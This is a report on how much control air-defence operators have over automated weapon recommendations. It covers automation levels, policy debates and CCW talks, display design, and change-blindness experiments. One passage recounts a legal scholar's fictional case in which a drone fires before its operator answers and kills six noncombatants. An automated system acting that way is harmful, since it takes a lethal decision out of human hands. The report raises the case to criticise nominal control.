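# Human control of weapon decisions when an operator must watch many threats at once

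## What the operator does and what meaningful human control requires

Air defence means finding aircraft, drones and missiles that may be about to attack a ship, a base or a city, and shooting down the ones that are. Computers now do nearly all of the finding and much of the sorting. In most systems a person still decides whether to shoot, and at the busiest times that person has dozens of objects on the screen and seconds for each. Designers disagree about whether software that keeps every object in view helps the operator decide or overwhelms them. Diplomats and lawyers disagree about how much the operator must know, and be able to do, before pressing the approve button counts as human control of a weapon.

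In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait, with fourteen aircraft and drones on its screens. The crew in the combat information center, the room from which they fight the ship, sees a fifteenth contact appear 32 nautical miles away. It is closing at 480 knots, which would put it overhead in four minutes. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft's transponder and recognises friendly aircraft by the coded reply, gets no reply. Ninety seconds later, the contact is 20 nautical miles away, and the software has moved it to the top of a list and recommends firing two missiles. An officer has perhaps a minute to approve or reject the recommendation.

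### From the first echo to the order to fire

The new symbol is a track, which is a single detected object as the system follows and displays it. The radar supplies only a string of echoes. Software joins them into a path and works out course, speed and height, while a crew member watches for common mistakes, such as one aircraft appearing as two tracks or two aircraft in close formation appearing as one. Nobody in the room can see the aircraft, so the crew bases every later judgement on the track, and even small errors in it carry through to those judgements.

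Identification is difficult because IFF can confirm a friend but not an enemy. Silence may mean a hostile pilot or a broken transponder. The crew therefore also checks whether the contact is following a civil air route, what kind of radar it is using, whether anyone answers a warning on the distress frequencies, and whether it is climbing or descending. The crew then gives the contact a label such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. Investigators of mistaken shootdowns repeatedly focus on this step.

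The next step is threat evaluation and weapon assignment, in which someone judges how dangerous each track is and decides which weapon, if any, to use against it. In *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, Truter (2016) described how software supports this step in ground-based air defence. The software gives each track a threat value, which may draw on its distance, course and altitude and on how near it will pass to what the battery is defending. It then searches for the allocation of weapons that leaves the attackers the smallest weighted chance of survival, and suggests it to a human operator. Many such systems are in service, but Truter noted that their workings are mostly confidential, so the open literature covers research models in more detail than the equipment on any particular ship.

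The operator approves a proposal that the software calculates from a threat value for each track. In the usual textbook form, the software minimises the sum, over all tracks, of V × (1 − p)^n, where V is the track's threat value, p is the chance that one shot destroys it and n is the number of shots assigned to it. For example, there might be two tracks and two missiles left, with p at 0.7 for any shot. If the threat values are 0.9 and 0.4, firing one missile at each track gives 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39, while firing both at the more dangerous track gives 0.081 + 0.4 = 0.481, so the software proposes one each. If the second threat value is 0.1 instead, one each gives 0.30 and both at the first track gives 0.181, so the software proposes firing both at the first track. An operator who sees only the proposal cannot tell how much it depends on the second threat value, and the formula used to calculate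 that value may have no term for an airliner that is off course.

Who gives the order depends on the service. On an American cruiser or destroyer, several people share the work. An identification supervisor assigns the label, and an anti-air warfare coordinator watches all the air threats and recommends engagements. The tactical action officer, who runs the room, can order a launch if the captain has delegated that power; otherwise the captain decides. A Patriot battery, the American ground-based missile unit, has a much smaller engagement crew, with a tactical control officer and an assistant at two consoles in a shelter on a truck. A battalion or higher headquarters with a wider view often holds the authority to engage aircraft, although the battery can normally fire in self-defence. Everyone in the chain must follow the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a force may shoot.

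The person with the authority to fire is often not the person who looked at the evidence. The captain or the battalion may receive only a label, a score and a recommendation.

### Situational awareness

To judge that recommendation, the operator needs what human-factors researchers call situational awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For the officer on the frigate, perception is noticing the fifteenth track, its height and the missing IFF reply. Understanding is recognising that a fast, silent, descending contact on a straight course could be an attack or a flight coming in to land at a coastal airport. Anticipation is working out where the track will be in a minute, and whether the ship will still have time for a second shot if the first misses.

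Each level depends on the one below it. An officer who never noticed that the track had begun to climb cannot reason about why it climbed. But accurate perception does not guarantee success at the higher levels, because a crew can read every number on the screen correctly and still misinterpret the situation. A display may therefore help at one level and hurt at another, for instance by making every track visible while leaving operators less time to think about each one.

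### Manual, automatic and the steps between

Air defence systems commonly offer a choice of modes. In manual and semi-automatic modes, the system fires only when a person orders it to. Writers on autonomous weapons call this having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew set beforehand, unless a person stops it. This is called having a human on the loop. *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, names the Skyshield and Phalanx guns as systems already in service that come close to full autonomy. Both are short-range weapons used against incoming missiles in the last stretch of flight.

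Two terms do not cover the range of arrangements in use. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale in 1978, originally for undersea robots, and researchers still use it. The right-hand column shows how it applies to an air defence console.

| Level | What the computer does | At the console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The operator picks a target and a weapon unaided |
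| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A list of every weapon that can reach the track |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A shortlist of two or three weapons |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Two missiles at this track" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | One press launches both missiles |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown to launch, with a hold-fire button |
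| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automatic fire, with a report of each launch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator must call up the record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Some launches may go unreported |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No means of intervening |

The software Truter described sits at level 4, or at level 5 if the approve button also launches. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that an operator who is still deciding has in effect consented rather than refused. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, gives a fictional example. A drone finds enemy fighters in a vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area and asks its operators for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one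 second left and kills six noncombatants. The request on the screen made the operator appear to be in the loop, but the drone could fire without an answer.

A single level of automation for a whole system can mislead, and Sheridan and two colleagues later proposed separate ratings for how a machine gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. Almost every modern air defence system would score high on gathering information, whatever firing mode the crew has chosen. Even a "manual" launch relies on a track built by software, and often on a software ranking of threats.

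An automatic mode still involves people, because someone chose to switch it on in a particular place and for a particular period. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory, accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible. For example, the required response may be too fast in point defence, the close-in protection of one ship or site. As an alternative, they describe control in advance, with limits on where, when and against what the system may act, and conditions under which it must stop. Somebody must then foresee the awkward cases, such as the presence of an airliner, before the shooting starts.

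### What counts as meaningful control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. Trabucco restates its three elements as information, action and accountability. Information means that the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why the system has proposed this object as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. Action means that a person must start the attack by a positive act. Accountability means that those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

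Trabucco is not convinced by proposals to require information, a positive act by the operator, or accountability. She argues that the law of armed conflict already demands the information, that a compulsory act gives up the speed autonomy offers, and that accountability applies after the event and so doesn't change how the weapon behaves. Her objection about information seems the weakest, at least for air defence, because a legal duty to be informed does little for an officer whose console shows a score without the reasons for it. Her objection about speed is stronger. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 600 knots may come over a frigate's radar horizon about 16 miles away, roughly a minute and a half before it hits, and faster missiles leave less time. If several arrive together, there could be no time for a separate decision on each. Trabucco prefers to look for control across the whole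 life of a weapon, including its design and the commander's decision to use it in a given area.

American policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 asked for a person to act at the start of each attack. The directive doesn't specify an act or a moment, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the setting, so a commander may exercise the judgement hours earlier by choosing a mode and its limits. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems from its special senior-level review if they defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks and target objects, not people. Defenders of the policy consider this realistic about missiles, but the word "appropriate" gives outsiders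 very little to check.

Boardman and McNeish draw on a NATO research group that tried to make meaningful human control checkable. The group identified six dimensions of control, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict how it will behave. Boardman and McNeish also discuss the opposite condition, which delegates at the UN have called nominal human control. Under nominal control, a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy, or to take the blame for a failure, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone". The NATO group also drafted sample engineering requirements from its six dimensions. The one on time says that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to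 understand, decide and act. The square brackets are in the original and mark where each project must supply a measurable figure, a gap that is typical of the subject so far.

### What states had and had not agreed by late 2026

Governments have argued over the same words in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) still included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of experts adopted a final report that contains the phrase "control and human judgment".

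The change of order was deliberate and contested, and although states reached consensus on the new wording, they agree much less on what it means. In the older phrase "human" modifies both nouns. In the newer one it may modify only the second, and Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that objected, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an account of the talks in the Korean news weekly 한겨레21. Greece accepted the new wording because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey's delegate read the phrase more narrowly, saying in remarks recorded in another United Nations transcript that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

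Pakistan had earlier offered a distinction between human judgement and human control that is more useful than the final text. As 한겨레21 reports it, human judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the power to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping one under way, or changing its method or target, and an officer could exercise judgement without having that power.

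The September report dropped several safeguards that were in the June draft. One would have required states to be able to predict, trace and explain a system's operation adequately, but Russia, India and Israel questioned what some of those terms meant. Another would have limited the number of engagements a system could carry out on its own. That limit would have been especially awkward for air defence, because the argument for automatic fire there is strongest when many missiles arrive at once.

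States did settle on a description of the systems they were discussing, which covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair recorded that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a missile battery whose automatic mode could kill a pilot would seem to fit even when its crew approves every shot. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that networks add a further difficulty. The sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the launcher that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so it isn't always possible to say in advance what "the system" consists of.

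None of this is binding yet. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own forms of control. Austria regretted last-minute deletions and asked for a mandate to negotiate. The full conference ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

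### A working test

Neither the treaty talks nor American policy supplies a measure of human control that can be applied to an operator at a console. From here on, this report therefore judges the evidence by a simpler working test, which has no legal standing. The test is whether the operator had adequate information, time to judge it, and a real ability to refuse.

Information covers three of the NATO dimensions: understanding the situation, understanding the system, and being able to predict what it will do. Time is a separate dimension. Article 36's three elements omit it, so an operator could satisfy them on paper by pressing a button within two seconds. The ability to refuse combines freedom of choice with the power to affect the system. It requires more than a positive act such as pressing a button marked "approve", which decides nothing if the software offers no alternative, if it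 fires anyway when the countdown ends, or if everyone in the room understands that nobody overrules it. Accountability matters a great deal but is not part of the test. It is hard to hold someone fairly to account for a decision when one of the three conditions was absent.

The officer on the frigate knows the track's speed and course, and the system has proposed firing two missiles. Whether the officer has enough information depends on whether the display also shows that the contact is descending towards an airport, and on whether the officer has looked at that reading. The officer has about a minute, during which fourteen other tracks also need attention. The officer can refuse the proposal, but if the contact is a missile, the ship may be lost. In automatic mode, the same three questions about information, time and the ability to refuse apply to whoever switched the mode on and set its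 limits. These questions test whether a person had control, not whether the decision was right. An officer can meet all three conditions and still shoot down an airliner, and a gun on automatic can save a ship whose crew had no time to judge anything.

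## The arguments for and against showing every threat

The officer on the frigate has fifteen tracks to watch and about a minute to decide about one of them. Whether that is enough time depends partly on how the screen displays the tracks. A designer could show all fifteen as equal symbols on a map, list them in order of danger, or remove the dozen that a program has scored as harmless. Each option leaves a different part of the officer's judgement to software.

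### Six ways to show the same tracks

The plain map is the oldest of these displays. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, by Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, described the American naval version as it stood in 1994, when surveillance could reach beyond 300 nautical miles and pick up more than 100 aircraft at once. A symbol showed each aircraft's position, speed, heading and identity. To read an aircraft's altitude, the officer had to select it with a trackball and press a button for a panel of text, then watch the altitude figure change to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A map can therefore show every track and still omit the most important fact about one of them, such as its descent.

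Some designers put a second view beside the map. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) used two such views in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation, of a frigate's air defence (*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*). One was a timeline that showed each aircraft as a bar sliding from right to left towards a red line marking the present. An attacking aircraft reached the ship when its whole bar had crossed the line. The other was a log, a table in which software recorded every change it detected in any aircraft.

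The log followed the design of CHEX ("Change History Explicit"), which *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes in detail. Each row gives an aircraft's number, the time and a few words on what changed. Users can sort the rows by any column, and selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map. It is hard to decide which changes to list, because aircraft constantly make small changes that nobody needs to know about. The log in the microworld recorded both trivial and critical changes, and Hodgetts and colleagues concluded that it needed a filter to bring the important ones to the top.

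A ranked list orders the tracks by threat score. The navy prototype that Dennehy and colleagues were building already ranked all tracks this way to guide the officer's attention. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which a trained program scores the drones and a human operator approves or changes its recommendations.

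Dimming and filtering both use the threat score to reduce clutter on the map. *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested a dimming system in which an algorithm continuously scored the aircraft and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Filtering removes those symbols altogether. Either way, someone has to choose the score below which a track fades or disappears, because the right cut-off can't be determined from the radar data alone. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* compared a medium and a high cut-off for an air defence task.

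| Display | What stays in view | What it leaves to software | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | Every track; some details only on request | Nothing about importance | Finding the dangerous tracks and noticing changes |
| Timeline | Every track, placed by arrival time | Predicting when each will arrive | Judging which arrivals are hostile |
| Log of changes | Every change detected | Defining and detecting a change | Picking out the changes that matter |
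| Ranked list | Every track, in order of score | Comparing the danger of all tracks | Noticing when the order is wrong |
| Dimming | Every track, some of them faint | Choosing which tracks to fade | Checking the faint ones |
| Filtering | Only tracks above the cut-off | Choosing which tracks to show at all | Judging those that remain |

Current equipment mixes full and filtered displays. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of systems from several vendors and recommends three layers: a map with alerts that always stays on screen, sensor panels that open on demand, and logs and reports further back. When the scene gets crowded, the software clusters low-priority tracks. With one gesture, the operator can also enter a "focus mode", which temporarily filters the nearly complete display down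 to the most urgent track.

No display shows everything the sensors detect, because the tracking software first discards echoes that it classes as rain, waves or birds. The dispute is about what should happen to a track once the system has created it.

### The case for keeping everything in view

An officer who can reject a recommendation to fire has no way to reject the omission of a threat from the screen. If a filter removes a missile, the ship holds its fire without anyone having decided that it should. Under the working test, the officer has lost the information and, with it, any real ability to refuse.

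A filter can also make mistakes that the person answerable for it will struggle to catch. If it hides a missile, the screen looks just as it would on a quiet day. A mistaken recommendation to shoot at an airliner is easier to catch, because the airliner is on the screen and someone may notice that it is following an air route. The crew can't learn much about how far to trust the filter from months of uneventful use, because those months look the same whether the filter is excellent or has never met the kind of attack it would miss.

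Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) raise a more general objection in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a study of why people in control rooms and intelligence agencies are still overwhelmed by data. They argue that no piece of data has a fixed importance, because what it means depends on what else is going on, what happened earlier, and what the observer expects and is trying to do. They cite a nuclear accident scenario that is hard to diagnose because the decisive reading is one that usually doesn't matter. They also cite the 1997 civil war in Zaire, when old reports about Kabila, a minor opposition figure, became important once he emerged as leader of the rebels. Anyone who had filtered those reports by their importance at the time would have discarded them.

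The same thing could happen to a threat score. A formula that weights speed heavily will put a light propeller aircraft near the bottom of the list, which is the right place for it unless it is carrying explosives. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call this weakness brittleness, meaning that heavily automated systems may cope badly with novel events or with conditions at the edge of those their designers had in mind. Ranked lists and dimming are open to this objection too, although they keep the misjudged track on the display, where a person could still find it.

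Designers usually reply that the hidden tracks are only a click away. Woods and colleagues had heard this many times and found it unconvincing. An operator must already suspect that a hidden track is worth seeing before calling it up, and the hard part of the job is noticing things that nobody was looking for. Their test of a good display is whether it helps operators notice such things. A filtered screen can pass this test for the tracks it shows, but not for the ones it hides.

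### The case against

Woods and colleagues also supply much of the argument against showing every threat. They open by quoting the economist Herbert Simon: "Information is not a scarce resource. Attention is." They distinguish available data, which is present somewhere on a screen, from observable data, whose significance a person can work out with the effort they can give it. Accident reports contain many examples of data that was available but not observable. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, hundreds of alarms and warnings went off within a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong explanations and ignoring readings that didn't fit. One operator said afterwards that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

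An air-defence operator who checks every aircraft in turn can quickly run out of time. In a simulation used by Hodgetts and colleagues, 62 students had at most ten aircraft on the screen at once and took an average of 4 to 5 seconds between selecting one aircraft and selecting the next. At roughly 4.5 seconds each, checking all ten would take about 45 seconds. The simulation's most urgent category was aircraft less than 15 seconds from their closest approach to the ship, and in 15 seconds an operator can check only three. An aircraft that turns towards the ship just after the operator has checked it could therefore arrive before the operator checks it again.

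At the same pace of 4.5 seconds per track, the officer on the frigate would need 67.5 seconds to check fifteen tracks once, which is longer than the minute available. A contact flying at 480 knots would cover nine nautical miles in those 67.5 seconds. Checking the hundred aircraft on the navy's 1994 map would take seven and a half minutes.

Operators look more often at the tracks that worry them than they would in a strict rotation, which leaves less time for the others. If an operator with ten tracks goes back to the most worrying one on every second look, each of the other nine goes unexamined for 81 seconds at a stretch.

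These figures may overstate or understate the time a real crew would need. A full cycle included reading the aircraft's details, classifying it, sometimes launching a missile at it, and finding the next one. Rechecking a track that already has a label may take much less time. If a recheck took a hypothetical 1.5 seconds, the operator could look at all ten tracks in 15 seconds. Real crews also divide the work. But classifying a real aircraft may take longer, because the students only counted how many of five indicators looked threatening and had no pilot to call on the radio. Either way, each added track delays checks of the others unless the operator can dismiss it at a glance.

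Studies of people supervising their own machines support the same conclusion. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots' scores for perceiving the status of their drones fell from 0.88 with five drones to 0.59 with ten, and recovered only to 0.63 with fifteen, while the mental load they reported kept rising. The comparison with air defence is loose and probably understates the difficulty of air defence, because a pilot's own drones don't try to conceal what they are doing.

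Those who favour showing fewer threats argue that a complete display can turn human control into a formality. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode gives its operators roughly 15 seconds to veto an engagement, which Cummings and colleagues judged too short to sort out false tracks or settle doubts about whether an aircraft was friendly. Showing more information would not have given the operators more time. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that people who check the reasoning of AI systems in network defence can oversee them only as well as their capacity allows, and that designs that assume a tireless reviewer offer false comfort. An operator who approves a launch after having time to read only three of the forty tracks on the screen has control in name only. The full display may even leave that operator worse off at an inquiry,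 because the information was available.

### What each side can say in reply

One argument for filtering is that operators don't have time to examine every track. An operator watching a hundred tracks already filters them by neglecting some, but without a deliberately chosen rule. Software applies the same rule at any hour, and engineers can test it on recorded traffic before the ship sails to count how many known threats it would have hidden. There is no comparable way to predict which tracks a tired officer will overlook.

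This seems right about ordinary traffic. It is less reassuring about the unfamiliar cases that worried Woods and colleagues, because recordings contain only situations someone has already encountered. A track that the officer overlooks is also easier to recover than one removed from the display. It remains visible to the rest of the crew, and a sudden turn may catch someone's eye, though experiments show that people miss visible changes surprisingly often.

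The counterargument for complete displays is that clutter comes from bad organisation much more than from the number of objects. Woods and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who said that when he looked out of a window he could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and colour, but he saw a house, trees and sky. They criticise an old design guideline that put the ideal share of lit pixels on a screen at 18%. They think extra marks can make a display easier to read if the marks help people see objects and relationships.

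In the navy prototype, Dennehy and colleagues drew each aircraft as a solid shape, tilted up if it was climbing and down if it was descending, with a shadow on the surface below to indicate its height. The officer could see a descent at a glance instead of opening a panel and watching a number. This kind of improvement shortens the cycle for each track, while filtering reduces the number of tracks. Cutting the cycle from 4.5 seconds to 3 would shorten a round of ten tracks from 45 seconds to 30, the same saving as hiding a third of them, without removing anything from the screen.

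Clearer displays can help only so much. *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2024) examines a trade-off in where to put extra information. Laying it over the map adds clutter, while putting it in a separate panel makes the operator's eyes travel. Timelines and logs usually go in a separate panel. Even when an operator can read everything about a track instantly, deciding whether a silent, descending aircraft is an attacker or a lost airliner still takes time.

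The two sides partly agree, since Woods and colleagues accept that every remedy for overload involves some selection. They want selection to strengthen the important part of a scene without blocking the rest, so that people can shift their attention when circumstances change. Dimming only partly meets this standard. The faint tracks keep their places on the map, but the software makes them harder to notice according to a ranking that may be wrong. Whether this matters depends on how often operators look at the faint tracks and catch the software's mistakes. The 27 experienced navy users in the trial by St. John and colleagues did spot-check them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems in general, still lists choosing which signals to show the overseer as an open challenge.

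### When hiding tracks pays

Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would need to measure. Let m0 be the share of real threats that an operator misses with everything on the screen, and m1 the share missed among the threats still in view when the screen holds fewer tracks. Let f be the share of real threats that the filter hides by mistake, and r the share of those that the operator recovers by checking. The total share of threats missed with the filter on is then

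f(1 − r) + (1 − f)m1

The left term counts the threats that the filter hid and nobody recovered, and the right term counts the threats that the operator missed even though they stayed in view.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m0 is 13%, m1 is 8% and f is 3%, and that the filter removes tracks completely, so r is zero. Out of 1,000 threats, the filter hides 30 and the operator misses about 78 of the other 970. That makes about 108 missed threats, or 10.8%, compared with 130 when everything is shown. The ship is therefore safer with the filter, even though it hides 30 real threats from the operator.

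The filter stops helping when its total reaches m0, which happens when f, the share of threats it hides, equals (m0 − m1) / (1 − r − m1). With these numbers, that share is about 5.4%, so the filter is just worth having if it hides one threat in twenty but not if it hides one in fifteen.

If the software dims tracks instead of removing them, and the operator recovers half of the threats it wrongly dims (r = 0.5), total misses fall to 9.3%. The break-even value of f, the highest error rate the ship can tolerate from the software, rises to about 12%, more than double its value when the operator cannot check the software's work.

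That result assumes that checking faint tracks takes no time away from bright ones, but given the time budget, it probably does. If the checks raised m1 from 8% to 10%, total misses would be 11.2%, which is worse than hiding the faint tracks outright. A designer also cannot estimate m1 just by running a trial with fewer aircraft, because the threats that pass a filter are mostly the obvious ones, and an operator should miss fewer of those than of threats picked at random.

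The formula also ignores false alarms. Because it counts only missed threats, a display that made operators quicker to fire at everything would look like an improvement, even if they shot down more airliners and friendly aircraft by mistake. Filtering could make such mistakes more or less likely. Operators won't order a shot at an airliner that the software has removed from the screen, but an airliner that stays bright after its neighbours have been cleared away may look more suspicious than it did in a crowd. A full comparison would need a second formula for harmless aircraft and a decision, which display research can't provide, about how many missed missiles are as bad as one destroyed airliner.

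Deception is a bigger gap in the formula, which treats f as a fixed property of the filter. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists an adversary actively trying to defeat the system among the things that set military work with robots apart. An attacker who learns that the software fades anything flying along a civil air route will fly along one. If every aircraft in a raid does so, f is 100% for that raid, and even an operator who recovers half of them lets the other half through. Against a complete display, an attacker can instead fill the sky with cheap decoys until m0 rises. Decoys that look dangerous enough would also get past a filter and raise m1.

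Finally, the formula counts all threats as equally dangerous. Suppose that each of the 30 hidden threats would do twice as much damage as any other. Counting them double raises the filter's score to about 138 per 1,000, which is worse than the complete display's score of about 134, assuming the display's 130 misses are spread evenly over both kinds of threat. If the hidden threats would do only half as much damage as the others, the filter is clearly better, at about 93 to the display's 128. Two filters with the same error rate can therefore deserve opposite verdicts, so a buyer needs the manufacturer to report how dangerous the hidden threats are as well as the error rate.

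## Experiments on what operators miss when there is too much to watch

The argument for showing less on an operator's screen depends on the assumption that people miss threats when everything is displayed. Psychologists have been testing that assumption for more than twenty years, mostly on students acting as radar operators. In experiments with the frigate simulation that Hodgetts and colleagues also used, participants missed about one critical change in eight, although every aircraft stayed in view. They missed some of these changes while looking at the aircraft that changed.

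### How overload reaches each level of awareness

Most breakdowns in situational awareness in aviation came from a failure to notice something, according to a study by Jones and Endsley cited in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009). Errors of diagnosis and prediction were less common.

Understanding suffers because it depends on memory. To recognise that a track has turned towards the ship, an operator has to remember its earlier course, which gets harder as tracks and other duties increase. The operator then makes wrong predictions because they are based on outdated information. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) describes how, in the frigate simulation, an aircraft's dot turns green when the participant classifies it as non-hostile. If the aircraft later becomes hostile, the dot stays green until the participant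 checks again.

Loss of awareness was also a factor when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024. Accident reports can seldom establish what an officer took in at a given second, but laboratory experiments with eye trackers come closer.

### Why a moving screen hides the change that matters

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change. A sudden change normally attracts attention because the visual system reacts to the brief flicker it makes, which stands out when nothing else is moving. On an air picture every symbol is moving, so one aircraft's turn competes with the small movements of all the others. A gradual change, such as a slow loss of height, may make no noticeable flicker.

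Most research on change detection has used still images, as Pitman and Wilson (2025) point out in *Change Blindness*. One exception is an experiment by Boot and colleagues, which Roberge-Vallières (2015) describes in a doctoral thesis, *La cécité aux changements*. Participants watched between 8 and 24 coloured dots moving over a grey disc for eight seconds. They missed about 10% of the changes, and did worse as the number of dots rose. They noticed new dots more easily than colour changes in existing dots. This matters for air defence because the dangerous change is often in a track the crew has already classified.

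Some of Boot's participants kept scanning the disc, while others fixed their eyes on the centre and waited. Those who kept scanning missed more, probably because people take in almost nothing while their eyes jump from one point to another. A radar operator can't just watch the map and wait, though, because reading an aircraft's details means looking away from it.

People are more likely to miss a change when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* (2008), Durlach, Kring and Bowens asked people to monitor a military map on which icons appeared and disappeared. Participants detected a change 79.6% of the time when it occurred alone and 69.3% of the time when it occurred with two others. They caught all three only 37% of the time. If each detection were independent, a 69.3% chance for each would give a 33% chance of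 catching all three, so independent misses are enough to explain the low figure. The chance of catching every change falls as the number of changes rises. Participants were also worse at noticing disappearances than appearances, which suggests that an operator may not notice when a filter removes a track.

An operator's other tasks also affect whether they notice changes. In an earlier experiment, Durlach and Chen (2003) found that detection fell below 50% when an icon changed just as the participant was finishing another task.

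*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) found similar trouble with only eight objects on the display. Participants checked whether each object was correctly labelled friendly, neutral or hostile, and answered questions on a second screen. When a label changed, the map went black and an alert on the second screen described the kind of change. Participants then had to pick out the object that had changed. On nearly a third of trials they needed two or more selections. On 15% of trials they made three wrong selections, and after that they did no better than guessing.

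Someone who was guessing would get the first choice wrong on seven trials in eight, so the participants usually did know the answer. But they knew from the alert that something had changed, and an operator on watch may get no alert. The blackout also removed the flicker that might have revealed the change, so the experiment is a better model of an officer turning back to the map after an interruption than of one who has been watching it throughout.

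### What draws the eye

Wickens and other researchers developed a family of models called SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value) to predict where people look when monitoring several things. Salience is how strongly something stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes to a distant part of the display, which discourages people from looking there. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks something new is to happen in an area. Value is the importance of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. The model adds salience, expectancy and value, subtracts effort, and predicts that people will look more often at areas with higher totals.

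On the frigate, the first three factors would do little to draw the officer's attention to a light aircraft flying slowly near the edge of the map. Its symbol looks like the others, it is far from the fast contact that worries the officer, and nothing has happened in that corner all day. The officer would look at it only because of its value, and only if the officer already suspected that it mattered.

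A later version, N-SEEV, adds an event for the person to notice and estimates the chance that the eye will reach it in time. Wickens and colleagues assumed two fixations a second and counted an event as missed if the eye hadn't reached it within 7.5 seconds, a limit they chose because it best fitted earlier data. That allows fifteen fixations, so an officer with fifteen tracks could look at each one once but would have no time to look at the panel of readings or the weapon controls.

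The model counts an event as noticed once the eye reaches it in time. Eye-tracking experiments show that this is too generous.

### Looking without seeing

Vachon, Vallieres and colleagues (2012), in *Nonexplicit change detection in complex dynamic settings*, used the frigate simulation to find out why people miss changes. Participants had to do four tasks at once. They classified each aircraft as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, shot at them, and watched for any aircraft that later turned hostile. They did not have to report changes. The researchers counted a change as detected if the participant acted on the aircraft within 15 seconds. An eye tracker recorded where each participant looked.

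*The Benefits and the Costs of Using Auditory Warning Messages* (Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants missed just over 13% of the critical changes. They were more likely to miss a change if their eyes had never landed on the aircraft, but they also missed changes they had looked at. Their pupils widened at those moments, though less than when they caught the change. Since pupils widen with mental effort, Vachon and colleagues concluded that the participants had begun to process the change but that their attention had failed before they became aware of it.

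It is less clear how often this happens. Roberge-Vallières reports that participants missed about 18% of the critical changes they had looked at both before and after the event. That is hard to reconcile with an overall miss rate of 13%, because changes they didn't look at should raise the overall rate.

The later experiment by Vallières and colleagues gives a firmer minimum for the share of missed changes that operators had looked at. The 26 students without a decision aid missed 13.2% of critical changes, and looked at 89.1% of the changed aircraft within 15 seconds. Even if they missed all of the 10.9% they didn't look at, they must have missed another 2.3% after looking, which is at least one in six of all their misses. The tracker counted any fixation within 50 pixels of an aircraft as a look, so a few of these looks may have been at a neighbouring aircraft.

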